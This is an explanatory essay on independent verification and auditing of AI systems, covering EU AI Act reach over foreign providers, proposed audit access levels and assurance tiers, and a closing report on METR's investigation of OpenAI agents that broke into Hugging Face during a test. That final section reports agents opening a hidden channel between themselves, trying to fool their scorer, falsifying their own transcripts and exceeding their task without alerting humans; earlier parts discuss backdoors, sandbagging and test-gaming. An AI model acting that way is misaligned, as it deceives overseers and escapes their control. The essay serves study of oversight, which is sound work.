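# Independent verification of deployed AI systems and the problem of binding operators across borders

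## What does it mean to verify an AI system independently, and who would be bound by it?

Independent verification of an AI system means somebody other than the company that built or runs it checks whether the company's claims about it are true. The claims may concern accuracy, safety, security or fair treatment. The checker may be a private auditor or a government inspector, and the law can also give the people affected by the system a right to ask questions. At present companies mostly check their own work. The European Union's 2024 AI Act, which sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is, is meant to change some of that. But the company is often in one country and the people its system affects are in another, an obstacle much older than AI.

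### A refused loan in Spain

A person in Spain applies to a local bank for a loan. The bank scores the application with a system it buys from a United States company that has no office in Europe. The score is low, the bank refuses the loan, and the applicant thinks the score is wrong.

Each party that might check the system has different evidence. The US company has the model, its training data and its own test results. The bank has the scores and, over time, a record of which borrowers repaid, though it doesn't learn whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The applicant has only a refusal letter. An outside auditor would have only what the US company agreed to hand over.

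Compelling a check is mostly the state's job. The AI Act puts credit scoring in its "high-risk" class, which carries heavy duties. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, includes a system that turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a number to support decisions on consumer credit. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because a July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses.

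Once the duties apply, a bank's financial supervisor will normally oversee its high-risk AI and can demand documents and data under the rules in the European Commission's *Article 74*. Spain's central bank, the Banco de España, expects to get this role for lending to individuals and has been preparing for it. A government bill, presented in La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), would put it in charge of supervising AI in the financial sector, with the Spanish AI agency AESIA as coordinator. Parliament was still taking amendments in June 2026, according to the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026).

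*Tratamiento automatizado de datos en la concesión de crédito* (Arroyo Amayuelas, 2025) finds the applicant's own rights spread over the EU's consumer credit directive, its data protection regulation (the GDPR) and the AI Act. Spain's government wrote the credit directive into national law only on 24 November 2026, by a decree that still needed the approval of Congress (RTVE, *El Gobierno limita el coste de los créditos al consumo*, 2026). Most of the decree takes effect on 25 January 2027 (El Español, *Entra en vigor la norma de Pedro Sánchez*, 2026). In May the Centro Europeo del Consumidor en España (2026), a consumer-advice body, said the draft gave borrowers whose solvency a machine had assessed the right to ask for a human to step in, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

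Those rights are useful, but they concern one decision. Nobody can tell from a single refusal letter whether the system misjudges thousands of similar people.

### Who the parties are

Under the AI Act's definitions, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider is a company or other body that develops an AI system, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The US company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Operator is the general word for a company that develops a system or puts it to use, and that a duty would therefore bind. The Act's own list of operators also includes importers, distributors, product manufacturers and authorised representatives (people or firms inside the EU who act for a provider).

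An affected person, such as the loan applicant, is anyone a system's output or action affects, whether or not that person uses the system. The Act applies to affected persons in the EU but does not define them. The European Parliament's draft included a definition, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, but the final law omits it. The Act mainly governs relations between companies and authorities, and *Actors*, a guide by the Austrian regulator RTR, points out that affected persons are not among the "actors" the Act recognises.

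The roles can also change with the contract. Suppose the US company keeps the system on its own servers and sells the bank only scores. In one of the Commission's examples, a credit agency runs a scoring system and passes the results to a lender, which makes the agency the deployer. On that reading, the US company would be both provider and deployer. The bank might be neither, even though it is the only party a Spanish authority can easily reach.

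### Who checks, and what kind of check it is

The company that sells an AI system, the customer that uses it, or an independent third party can check it. The US company knows its system best but has the most to lose from a bad result. The bank wants scores that predict repayment, but it cares much less about wrongly refusing a few good borrowers, and it usually cannot see inside the product. A third party has no financial stake in the result, as long as its pay doesn't depend on what it finds.

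In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent case for third-party checks. They write that outsiders often have the credibility that companies lack, but not the companies' access to the systems. They also doubt that self-checking works even among honest people, because safety staff come under pressure to sign off before a launch date and close-knit teams talk themselves out of their concerns.

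People often confuse verification, evaluation and audit. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a system, or of the organisation behind it. Running 10,000 old loan files through the scoring system and comparing error rates for men and women would be an evaluation. In an audit, which is broader, a qualified outsider examines a company's records, technology, practices and claims against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. The auditor of the scoring company might run the same test, but would also ask who chose the 10,000 files and what the company did the last time a test went badly.

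Certification has a narrower result, a certificate from a recognised body confirming that a product or company meets a fixed set of requirements. Government inspection differs from all of these because an inspector's power doesn't depend on being invited.

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, in a text that does not yet include the July 2026 amendments, the provider of a "high-risk" credit-scoring system assesses it by "internal control" before it goes on sale in Europe, without a notified body (the EU's term for an officially designated outside assessor). Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* explains that the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation and checks its own design and development process. The provider can then put the CE mark on the product to declare that the system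 meets the rules. The Commission can bring in notified bodies for these systems later, after weighing how well internal control has worked and whether enough assessors exist.

### Why publishing the results is not enough

Making companies publish more and letting everyone judge is a cheaper approach, but Brundage and colleagues think it is not enough on its own, although they support more publication. Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as trade secrets or the exact weaknesses of a safeguard. Much of what they do publish means little to readers without training. Companies also choose what to release, and their public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test or show whether someone softened or withheld a poor result.

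All of this applies to the loan. The training data consists of real people's financial histories, which no one should post online. Publishing the formula would help some applicants make their finances look better than they are. The company's claim that its system was "95% accurate" would be nearly useless unless people knew whose loans were used to calculate the figure and what counted as an error.

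Worse, a company could tune an AI system to do well on the tests it expects, so that its published score looks excellent. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.

Brundage and colleagues have a stake in independent auditing. Brundage runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes it, and some co-authors work at organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. Their paper covers developers of the most capable AI systems and sets aside companies that only deploy what others build, so a small credit-scoring firm is probably outside its scope. But the paper's reasoning about secrecy and selective disclosure does not depend on the size of the model, and if the firm's scoring system runs on someone else's large model,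 auditing the firm alone would leave that model unchecked.

### The case against

Many people in industry would say that outside checks cost money, expose secrets and certify very little. Brundage and colleagues concede much of this. They acknowledge that deeper audits cost more, that some of the cost is permanent, and that careful companies put themselves at a disadvantage if they alone pay for audits. They also worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and they propose a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, so that a light review cannot pass for a thorough one.

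The objection about secrets looks the weakest, because companies already show their financial records to auditors and potential buyers, and pay security testers to break into their networks, under strict confidentiality terms.

Spain has a little evidence on how much effort compliance takes. Its government ran a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which officials and companies spent more than a year comparing eleven high-risk systems with the requirements of the AI Act. Infobae's *Once empresas someten sistemas de IA de alto riesgo* (2026) reports that the effort depended more on the complexity and maturity of the system than on the size of the organisation, and that the hard part was turning the rules into working internal procedures. The sample is small, and a trial designed to help companies comply is gentler than an inspection designed to find violations. Still, the finding weakens the claim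 that such rules simply crush small firms.

The objection that checks certify little is harder to answer. It depends on what outside checkers have found when companies gave them access, so arguments from principle cannot settle it.

### A system that keeps changing

Unlike a bridge, the scoring system may change substantially within months of passing inspection. The US company can retrain the model on new data, and the bank can raise the score it requires for approval, which changes who gets a loan without changing the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They have fast-moving large models in mind, and a credit model probably ages more slowly.

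A verification result can become outdated even if the code doesn't change. The average Spanish microloan is 300 euros over 30 days, according to RTVE. Under the November decree, borrowers must be allowed to repay high-cost loans like these in at least three monthly instalments. A model trained to predict who repays within a month would now have to predict who repays over a longer period, and last year's test results would be a poor guide to how well it does that.

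The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which means a change that the provider did not foresee in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system goes on learning after its sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count. The provider therefore decides much of what counts as a substantial modification. A change in the borrowers is not a modification of the system at all, and the Act leaves it to the provider's own monitoring after sale.

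Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. They want periodic in-depth reviews, a new review after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. This is sensible, but it requires standing access to the company rather than a single visit, and that access is harder to get from an unwilling company on another continent.

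### Making a rule and enforcing it

On paper, the AI Act binds the US company. The scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, covers providers that sell into the EU wherever they are based. It also covers providers and deployers abroad if someone uses their system's output inside the EU, which would include the company that sells only scores. AESIA's director, Alberto Gago, told a business audience in October that any company operating in the European market must follow the Act wherever it has its headquarters, according to Europa Press' *AESIA reafirma su compromiso*. He is correct about what the law requires, but enforcing it against the company is a separate problem.

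International lawyers distinguish a state's jurisdiction to prescribe from its jurisdiction to enforce. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for people, companies and conduct, including some beyond the state's borders. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience, for instance by arresting someone, seizing evidence or inspecting a building. Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, takes the classic statement of both from the Lotus case of 1927, a dispute over Turkey's prosecution of a French ship's officer after a collision at sea. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have "a wide measure of discretion" in applying their laws to acts outside their territory. It also held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State" unless a rule of international law permits it.

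Ryngaert thinks the generous half of that judgment overstates what states do. In practice they look for an accepted ground, such as conduct on their own soil or the nationality of the person concerned. The EU has a solid ground because sales into its market take place on its territory, and it has already relied on this to make US technology companies follow its data protection rules. The strict half has lasted better, but its limits are less clear online, where lawyers still dispute whether a state may order a company to produce data stored abroad. That dispute matters a good deal to a supervisor who wants to see a model's training records.

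Ryngaert writes that a law reaching abroad can remain "dead-letter" without cooperation from the other state. The Spanish supervisor can examine the bank's files, but it needs help from US authorities to inspect the US company's offices or collect a fine from its American bank account. European regulators have already fined foreign companies that did not pay. The supervisor has the most power over the bank, which is in Spain and needs a licence to lend.

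## How would an outside audit of an AI company work?

Even if a company abroad agrees to an audit, someone has to decide what the auditor may examine, for how long, and how far to trust the resulting report. These became practical questions in late 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The promise follows from an accord that President Trump and company executives signed in September. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the one-page document as voluntary and lacking detailed technical standards for what the auditor must test.

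The fullest attempt to fill that gap is still the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues. It concerns "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best available. Under its eight principles, an audit should cover four kinds of risk, look at the company as a whole, and state how much confidence its evidence supports. Auditors should have deep but secure access and keep monitoring the company after the first report. They should be experts, independent of the company (which is hard to arrange when it pays them), and should use a rigorous method and explain their results clearly. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no such auditing existed when they wrote.

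### Four kinds of risk in one company

The first three risks are deliberate misuse, such as a cyberattack; behaviour that neither the developer nor the user intended; and theft of, or tampering with, models and data. The fourth is "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. If a general-purpose model misjudged thousands of loan applicants, that would probably count as unintended behaviour.

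Brundage and colleagues tested the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The four categories covered every case except those involving specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, and those in which nobody suffered very significant harm. This is a decent check, but a catalogue of past incidents can't include kinds of harm that haven't happened yet. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they let AI do their analysis.

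Brundage and colleagues want to audit the whole company because an auditor can be right about one product and still mislead people about the risk. Suppose the auditor tests a public chatbot thoroughly and finds it well controlled, while the company's engineers use a stronger internal model with fewer restrictions and permission to run code. The report would be accurate but would leave out the dangerous system. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and give other examples. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single chat but help with it when other software chains many small steps together. A company may also guard its public interface well but its stored models badly, so that a thief could get a model without any of the safeguards.

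The auditor has to examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and the way the company makes decisions. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so the auditor can use records of how the company used its chips to detect a model it didn't mention.

### What the company has to live up to

An audit needs criteria, and Brundage and colleagues concede that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set exists for frontier AI. For now, auditors would have to assemble one from laws, industry practice, expert judgement and the company's own promises. Those promises can be so weak that confirming them provides almost no information, as when a company claims only that it thought about safety before a launch.

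Detailed criteria, however, encourage box-ticking. The paper cites Goodhart's Law, the observation that people who have to hit a measurable target tend to pursue the measure and forget its purpose. It proposes keeping an audit's goals general and stable but letting the methods change with the technology. Auditors would choose their own tests and could write down the questions and pass marks before seeing any results. The company would promise not to keep the test questions or train on them, and the auditor could include recognisable dummy items to find out later whether it had done either.

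This is a reasonable defence against box-ticking, but it relies heavily on the auditors' judgement, and two competent teams might reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Brundage and colleagues want somebody to measure how often that happens, which would at least show whether the problem is serious.

### What an auditor can see

In the shallowest form of access, which researchers call black-box access, the auditor sends questions to the model through a programming interface (an API) and reads the answers. The company may still give the auditor more than customers get, by switching off safety filters, showing the model's written reasoning, or supplying a "helpful-only" version that wasn't trained to refuse. The helpful-only version is useful because the auditor can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task.

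With deeper access, an auditor can examine the numbers inside a language model. The model has billions of weights, which are numbers set during training. When text comes in, the model combines it with the weights in one layer after another, and the intermediate results are called activations. The last step produces a raw score, or logit, for every possible next word or word fragment, and software turns the scores into probabilities. An auditor who sees the probabilities may notice that a dangerous answer was almost as likely as a harmless one, even though the dangerous answer could easily be absent from a handful of sampled replies.

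Full (white-box) access lets the auditor read and change the model's activations. The auditor can also compute gradients, which show how the output would shift if a number in the model or its input changed slightly, and use them to search systematically for an input that breaks a safeguard. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. This can bring out an ability that earlier safety training hid but did not remove. Grey-box access is anything between black-box and white-box access.

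The labels "black-box" and "grey-box" are not used consistently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies written reasoning as black-box and logits as grey-box. The glossary in Brundage and colleagues' paper lists both as grey-box, yet their lowest level of audit, which they describe as black-box, includes both. An audit report's list of what the auditor saw is therefore a more reliable guide to the auditor's access than the label.

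Much of the evidence is outside the model. Training records include the data, saved versions of the model from different stages, and logs of computing use. System logs record what the deployed product did. Governance papers include board minutes, release checklists and email threads in which somebody raised a concern. These records can show whether the company ran a test five times and published the best result, which access to the model would not reveal. Auditors can also interview staff to find out whether they follow the written procedure. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

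### Are queries enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement that querying a system is not enough to audit it rigorously. Charnock and colleagues, who share an author with that paper and draw on it heavily, give the main reasons. Evaluators can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and what they find depends on how skilfully they write their queries. Queries are also unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a safeguard) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off).

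Trying every possible trigger is not a practical way for an auditor to find a backdoor. If the trigger were a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about 3 × 10²³ possibilities. Testing them all at a thousand queries a second would take roughly ten trillion years.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors need at least black-box access. Black-box queries are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk for the company than deeper access. They also write that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the answers come from the system on sale.

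Cen has since helped to test what auditors gain from deeper access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied each auditor's size, how much of the target model it could access and how many queries it could make.

One task was to estimate a "fairness gap", the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 simple classifiers with known gaps. Letting the auditor see inside them reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's own network was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. An auditor could probably measure such a gap in the Spanish bank's scoring system without seeing the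 US company's code.

In another task, the company cheated by sometimes answering the auditor's query with the model's answer to a different input, one chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no answer scored 0.5, however many queries they made. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08, seeing the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. Detection therefore depended on access, but even with all three the average was only about 0.7, so much of the cheating would still have gone undetected.

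The last task was to tell lies from honest replies in four openly available language models. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' internals scored 0.90. With 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, the score was 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and that layer, it was 0.98. Access to more layers added very little. But these detectors had trained on one kind of lie, told by models instructed to deceive. On other kinds, even the auditors with the most data and access averaged only 0.67.

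These are laboratory tasks, and the classifiers in the first two are tiny, but the results suggest that some audits don't need full access. A regulator worried about unequal treatment could ask for plenty of queries without requesting the weights, while one worried about deception has a much stronger case for inspecting the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues also point to an earlier auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team with only API access did not.

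### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

Companies have real reasons to fear leaks. Charnock and colleagues note that a skilled evaluator can work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns. Someone who tests safety filters also learns how to get past them, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them.

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with evaluators who would work inside their offices, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone placed at one company from working at a rival at the same time. Confidentiality terms don't remove the conflict over what evaluators can see. One person who knew of past dealings told Reuters that, to judge the risk, an evaluator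 may need information that the company regards as a trade secret, which leads to arguments and redactions.

Most of the safeguards for a company's sensitive material are already used in other industries: non-disclosure agreements, background checks, supervised reading rooms, accounts that expire, and splitting the material among several auditors. An auditor can also use many grey-box and white-box tools through an API while the weights stay on the company's servers.

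A more technical remedy relies on secure enclaves, sealed-off parts of a processor. The owner of the machine can't read what runs inside an enclave, and the chip signs a statement of exactly what it ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a design in which the company loads its model into the enclave and the auditor loads the test. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed result with a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. This keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the test questions hidden from the company. Customers can later check that their answers come from the model that was tested.

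Microsoft already offers a service that runs language models in this kind of hardware, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats the approach as close to practical. Auditing a frontier model this way is harder. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried confidential evaluations in enclaves by January 2026, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues write that such privacy tools still need to become more efficient and easier to operate. An enclave can also prove only which model took the test, not that the company has no other model.

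### The four assurance levels

Each of the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) allows the auditor to take less on trust than the one below.

An **AAL-1** audit provides limited assurance. It covers one system and usually takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor gets API access to several versions of the model, can turn the safety filters on and off, talks to a few key staff and reads a limited set of internal documents. For everything else, the auditor relies on what the company says, including its signed statements about how it trained the model. The audit can catch dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious contradictions between the company's policies and its documents. It can't rule out abilities that only expert prompting would reveal, systems that nobody mentioned, or deliberate concealment. An auditor could fairly conclude that three weeks of testing produced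 no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Some other professions wouldn't call this an audit at all, according to the paper itself.

At **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)**, the auditor starts checking the company's documents against direct evidence, which takes months at least. Access is grey-box and extends to samples of training and testing logs, past incidents, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and interviews across several departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and looks for "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly. The auditor also compares a statistical signature of the tested model with that of the one on sale, because providers sometimes substitute a weaker model when their servers are overloaded, without telling evaluators. AAL-2 can expose negligence and cherry-picked results in the areas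 the auditor samples. But the auditor still has to trust that those areas are typical and that the company isn't actively lying, so a secret training run could go undetected.

At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, the lead auditor stays for years, has white-box access to every model and may examine any system or decision. The auditors review major training runs and launches as they happen, and read internal messages about safety. They should be able to rule out most concealment, including any undisclosed training run above an agreed size. They must still trust that their monitoring equipment works, that nobody tampered with the hardware before it arrived, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

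At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, auditors assume the company will cheat if it can. Several independently selected teams monitor it continuously, inspect buildings at short notice, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and pay rewards to whistleblowers. This is meant to catch even fairly small hidden training runs and, according to the paper, might one day serve to check promises between the United States and China. A completely new trick or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography could still defeat it. The second possibility looks less remote than it did in January. CNA reports that the White House has had to give assurances that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

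Brundage and colleagues guess, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million a year at the top two levels. The largest developers can afford that, but a small company selling credit scores could not easily pay even the lowest figure. Copying this scheme for ordinary high-risk systems would therefore be a mistake.

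They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 was feasible when they wrote, and they count the non-profit evaluator METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026.

It is doubtful that anyone has reached AAL-2. In November 2026 OpenAI announced assessments by four research labs, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the terms. Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, which is long enough for AAL-2. But OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which staff Apollo may talk to. Transluce gets only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in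 advance. Mother Jones is a hostile source, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms it describes leave the assessors relying on the company for much of what they see, which is closer to AAL-1.

### Why the top two levels are out of reach

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, though they named three obstacles.

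The hardest thing to verify is that the company has disclosed everything, because an auditor can check all the material provided and still not know what is missing. Somebody can switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. One answer is to account for computing power. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips continuously for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If its declared work adds up to 6.9 million, the auditor has to find out whether the chips were idle for the other 300,000 or were running an undisclosed model. This works only if the company's logs are accurate, so researchers are trying to develop "proof of training", cryptographic evidence of how a company used its chips. Rewarding whistleblowers is a much cheaper way to uncover what a company has not disclosed.

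The next obstacle is secrecy, because the information that would resolve an auditor's doubts is often what the company most needs to protect. Besides enclaves, another proposed solution is zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its model, such as that it passes a fairness test, without revealing anything else. For now, these proofs require too much computation to use on large systems.

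Continuous monitoring comes last because the tools to alert an auditor to every important change don't exist yet. A low-tech substitute is to station auditors permanently inside the company, as US regulators do at nuclear plants and the biggest banks. The authors want the leading developers to try the upper levels early. AVERI plans to run some pilots itself, though Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it isn't trying to become the auditor.

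### How a finding expires

Findings can expire automatically only if auditors specify the model version, safety settings, and form of customer access for which each finding holds. A material change may void a finding, or may only lower its level until someone has checked again.

A developer's assistant might pass an AAL-2 audit in March. In April, the developer might retrain the model on newer data and let it run code for the first time.

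| Finding in March | What it depended on | After the April update |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't reliably help with a new kind of cyberattack | The March model, unable to run code | Void, because both conditions have changed |
| The safety filter stops nearly all forbidden requests | The same filter and the same model | Suspended until the auditor reruns the automated test |
| The company followed its own release checklist | Records of the March release | Still true of March, but the auditor must check April separately |
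| Only a few named employees can copy the weights | The same storage and access rules | Still valid, if the new weights are in the same place |

A customer who reads the March report in May and sees only "passed" will be wrong about the cyberattack risk, which is probably the most important finding. To update the report, the auditor only needs to run new tests for two of the four findings and check some paperwork for a third.

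Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, the April update would trigger its own review. In-depth reviews of matters that change slowly, such as safety culture and security, would happen only once or twice a year.

Somebody also has to decide which changes are big enough to count, and the field has no agreed threshold. If the company decides, the scheme has the same weakness as the EU's rule on "substantial modification", which leaves much of the judgement to the provider. Automated monitoring would help, but outsiders can detect a change in the weights more easily than a change in the hidden instructions or filters around the model. Research on detecting changes to those instructions and filters has barely begun.

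Companies also object to the delay, with some reason. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can mostly run tests they already have, and they can't design new ones or repeat those that fail. But over 20 business days, a company may change its model so much that evaluators finish testing a version nobody will use. If a developer updated its model every month, evaluators would have about one working day between full evaluations.

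## What have outside checks of AI systems found, and what did they miss?

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI that were supposed to be taking a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the incident, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually open about its methods and shortcomings.

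No regulator ordered the inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had just called for outside researchers to investigate the most serious incidents of this kind, or at least to review companies' own investigations. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the result as a third-party assessment that informed the company's own analysis.

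### Six days inside OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. The test's developers estimate that about 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, so many agents unintentionally got an impossible task.

METR agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning and teamwork. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and added one of the questions. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went or how training had produced the behaviour. It also did not cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

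METR planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and written reasoning, and then about 200 more. It also provided 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up, but most arrived late on the last day. METR couldn't tell how much was missing, so on a second visit it drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and METR could trace only three of those to its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that METR had about 30% of the relevant activity.

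OpenAI then invited the researchers back a third time and gave them about 1,200 transcripts selected with a simple text search. Some overlapped with the earlier set, bringing the total to about 1,300. When METR repeated its random check, it found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author of six more. METR learned only on this visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report written after the first two days would have missed the falsification, and its readers could not have detected the omission.

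### What METR found

Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, by writing to a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

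The most useful finding is METR's conclusion that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The Decoder, summarising OpenAI's first account, had written that they broke in to steal solutions. But the agents already had the answers, because they had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of setting up the message board. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly, and they hoped that records of other test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how to fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check.

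If the agents had been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have addressed the problem by securing the answers better. Agents that will do almost anything to pass an impossible test are a harder problem, because better security would only lead them to try something else.

The agents' written reasoning also showed that many knew the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

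At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained faked entries in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another or altered the result. The fakes METR spotted were small and obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

### What METR could not check

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or fragments of words), far more than three people could read in six days. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. This used about $400,000 worth of model credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. METR took no payment, but it is fair to ask whether free credits compromise an investigator's independence.

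The AI readers made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that weren't there. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR checked what it could by hand and still expects some errors remain. It also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled it on purpose.

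Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge made a similar criticism to reporters, describing flawed tools supporting "completely inadequate human time". The criticism is right, but so is METR's reply that nobody could have covered this much material in the time available without AI readers. The simple counts deserve more trust than the anecdotes, because METR tested its coverage of the message board with random samples, whereas an AI reader picked out and summarised many of the stories about individual agents.

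The review also had gaps unrelated to the AI readers. METR couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. METR also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each set of data. It relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though it saw no sign of redaction. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that held it, so they could have deleted messages, although METR thinks this is unlikely.

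OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR says that the report discloses any other removal that was important to its conclusions. But METR also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected its decisions about drafting and redaction.

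The report also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, where a commenter blamed OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if necessary. That seems reasonable, although an investigator with that access would still have had a thousand enormous transcripts to read.

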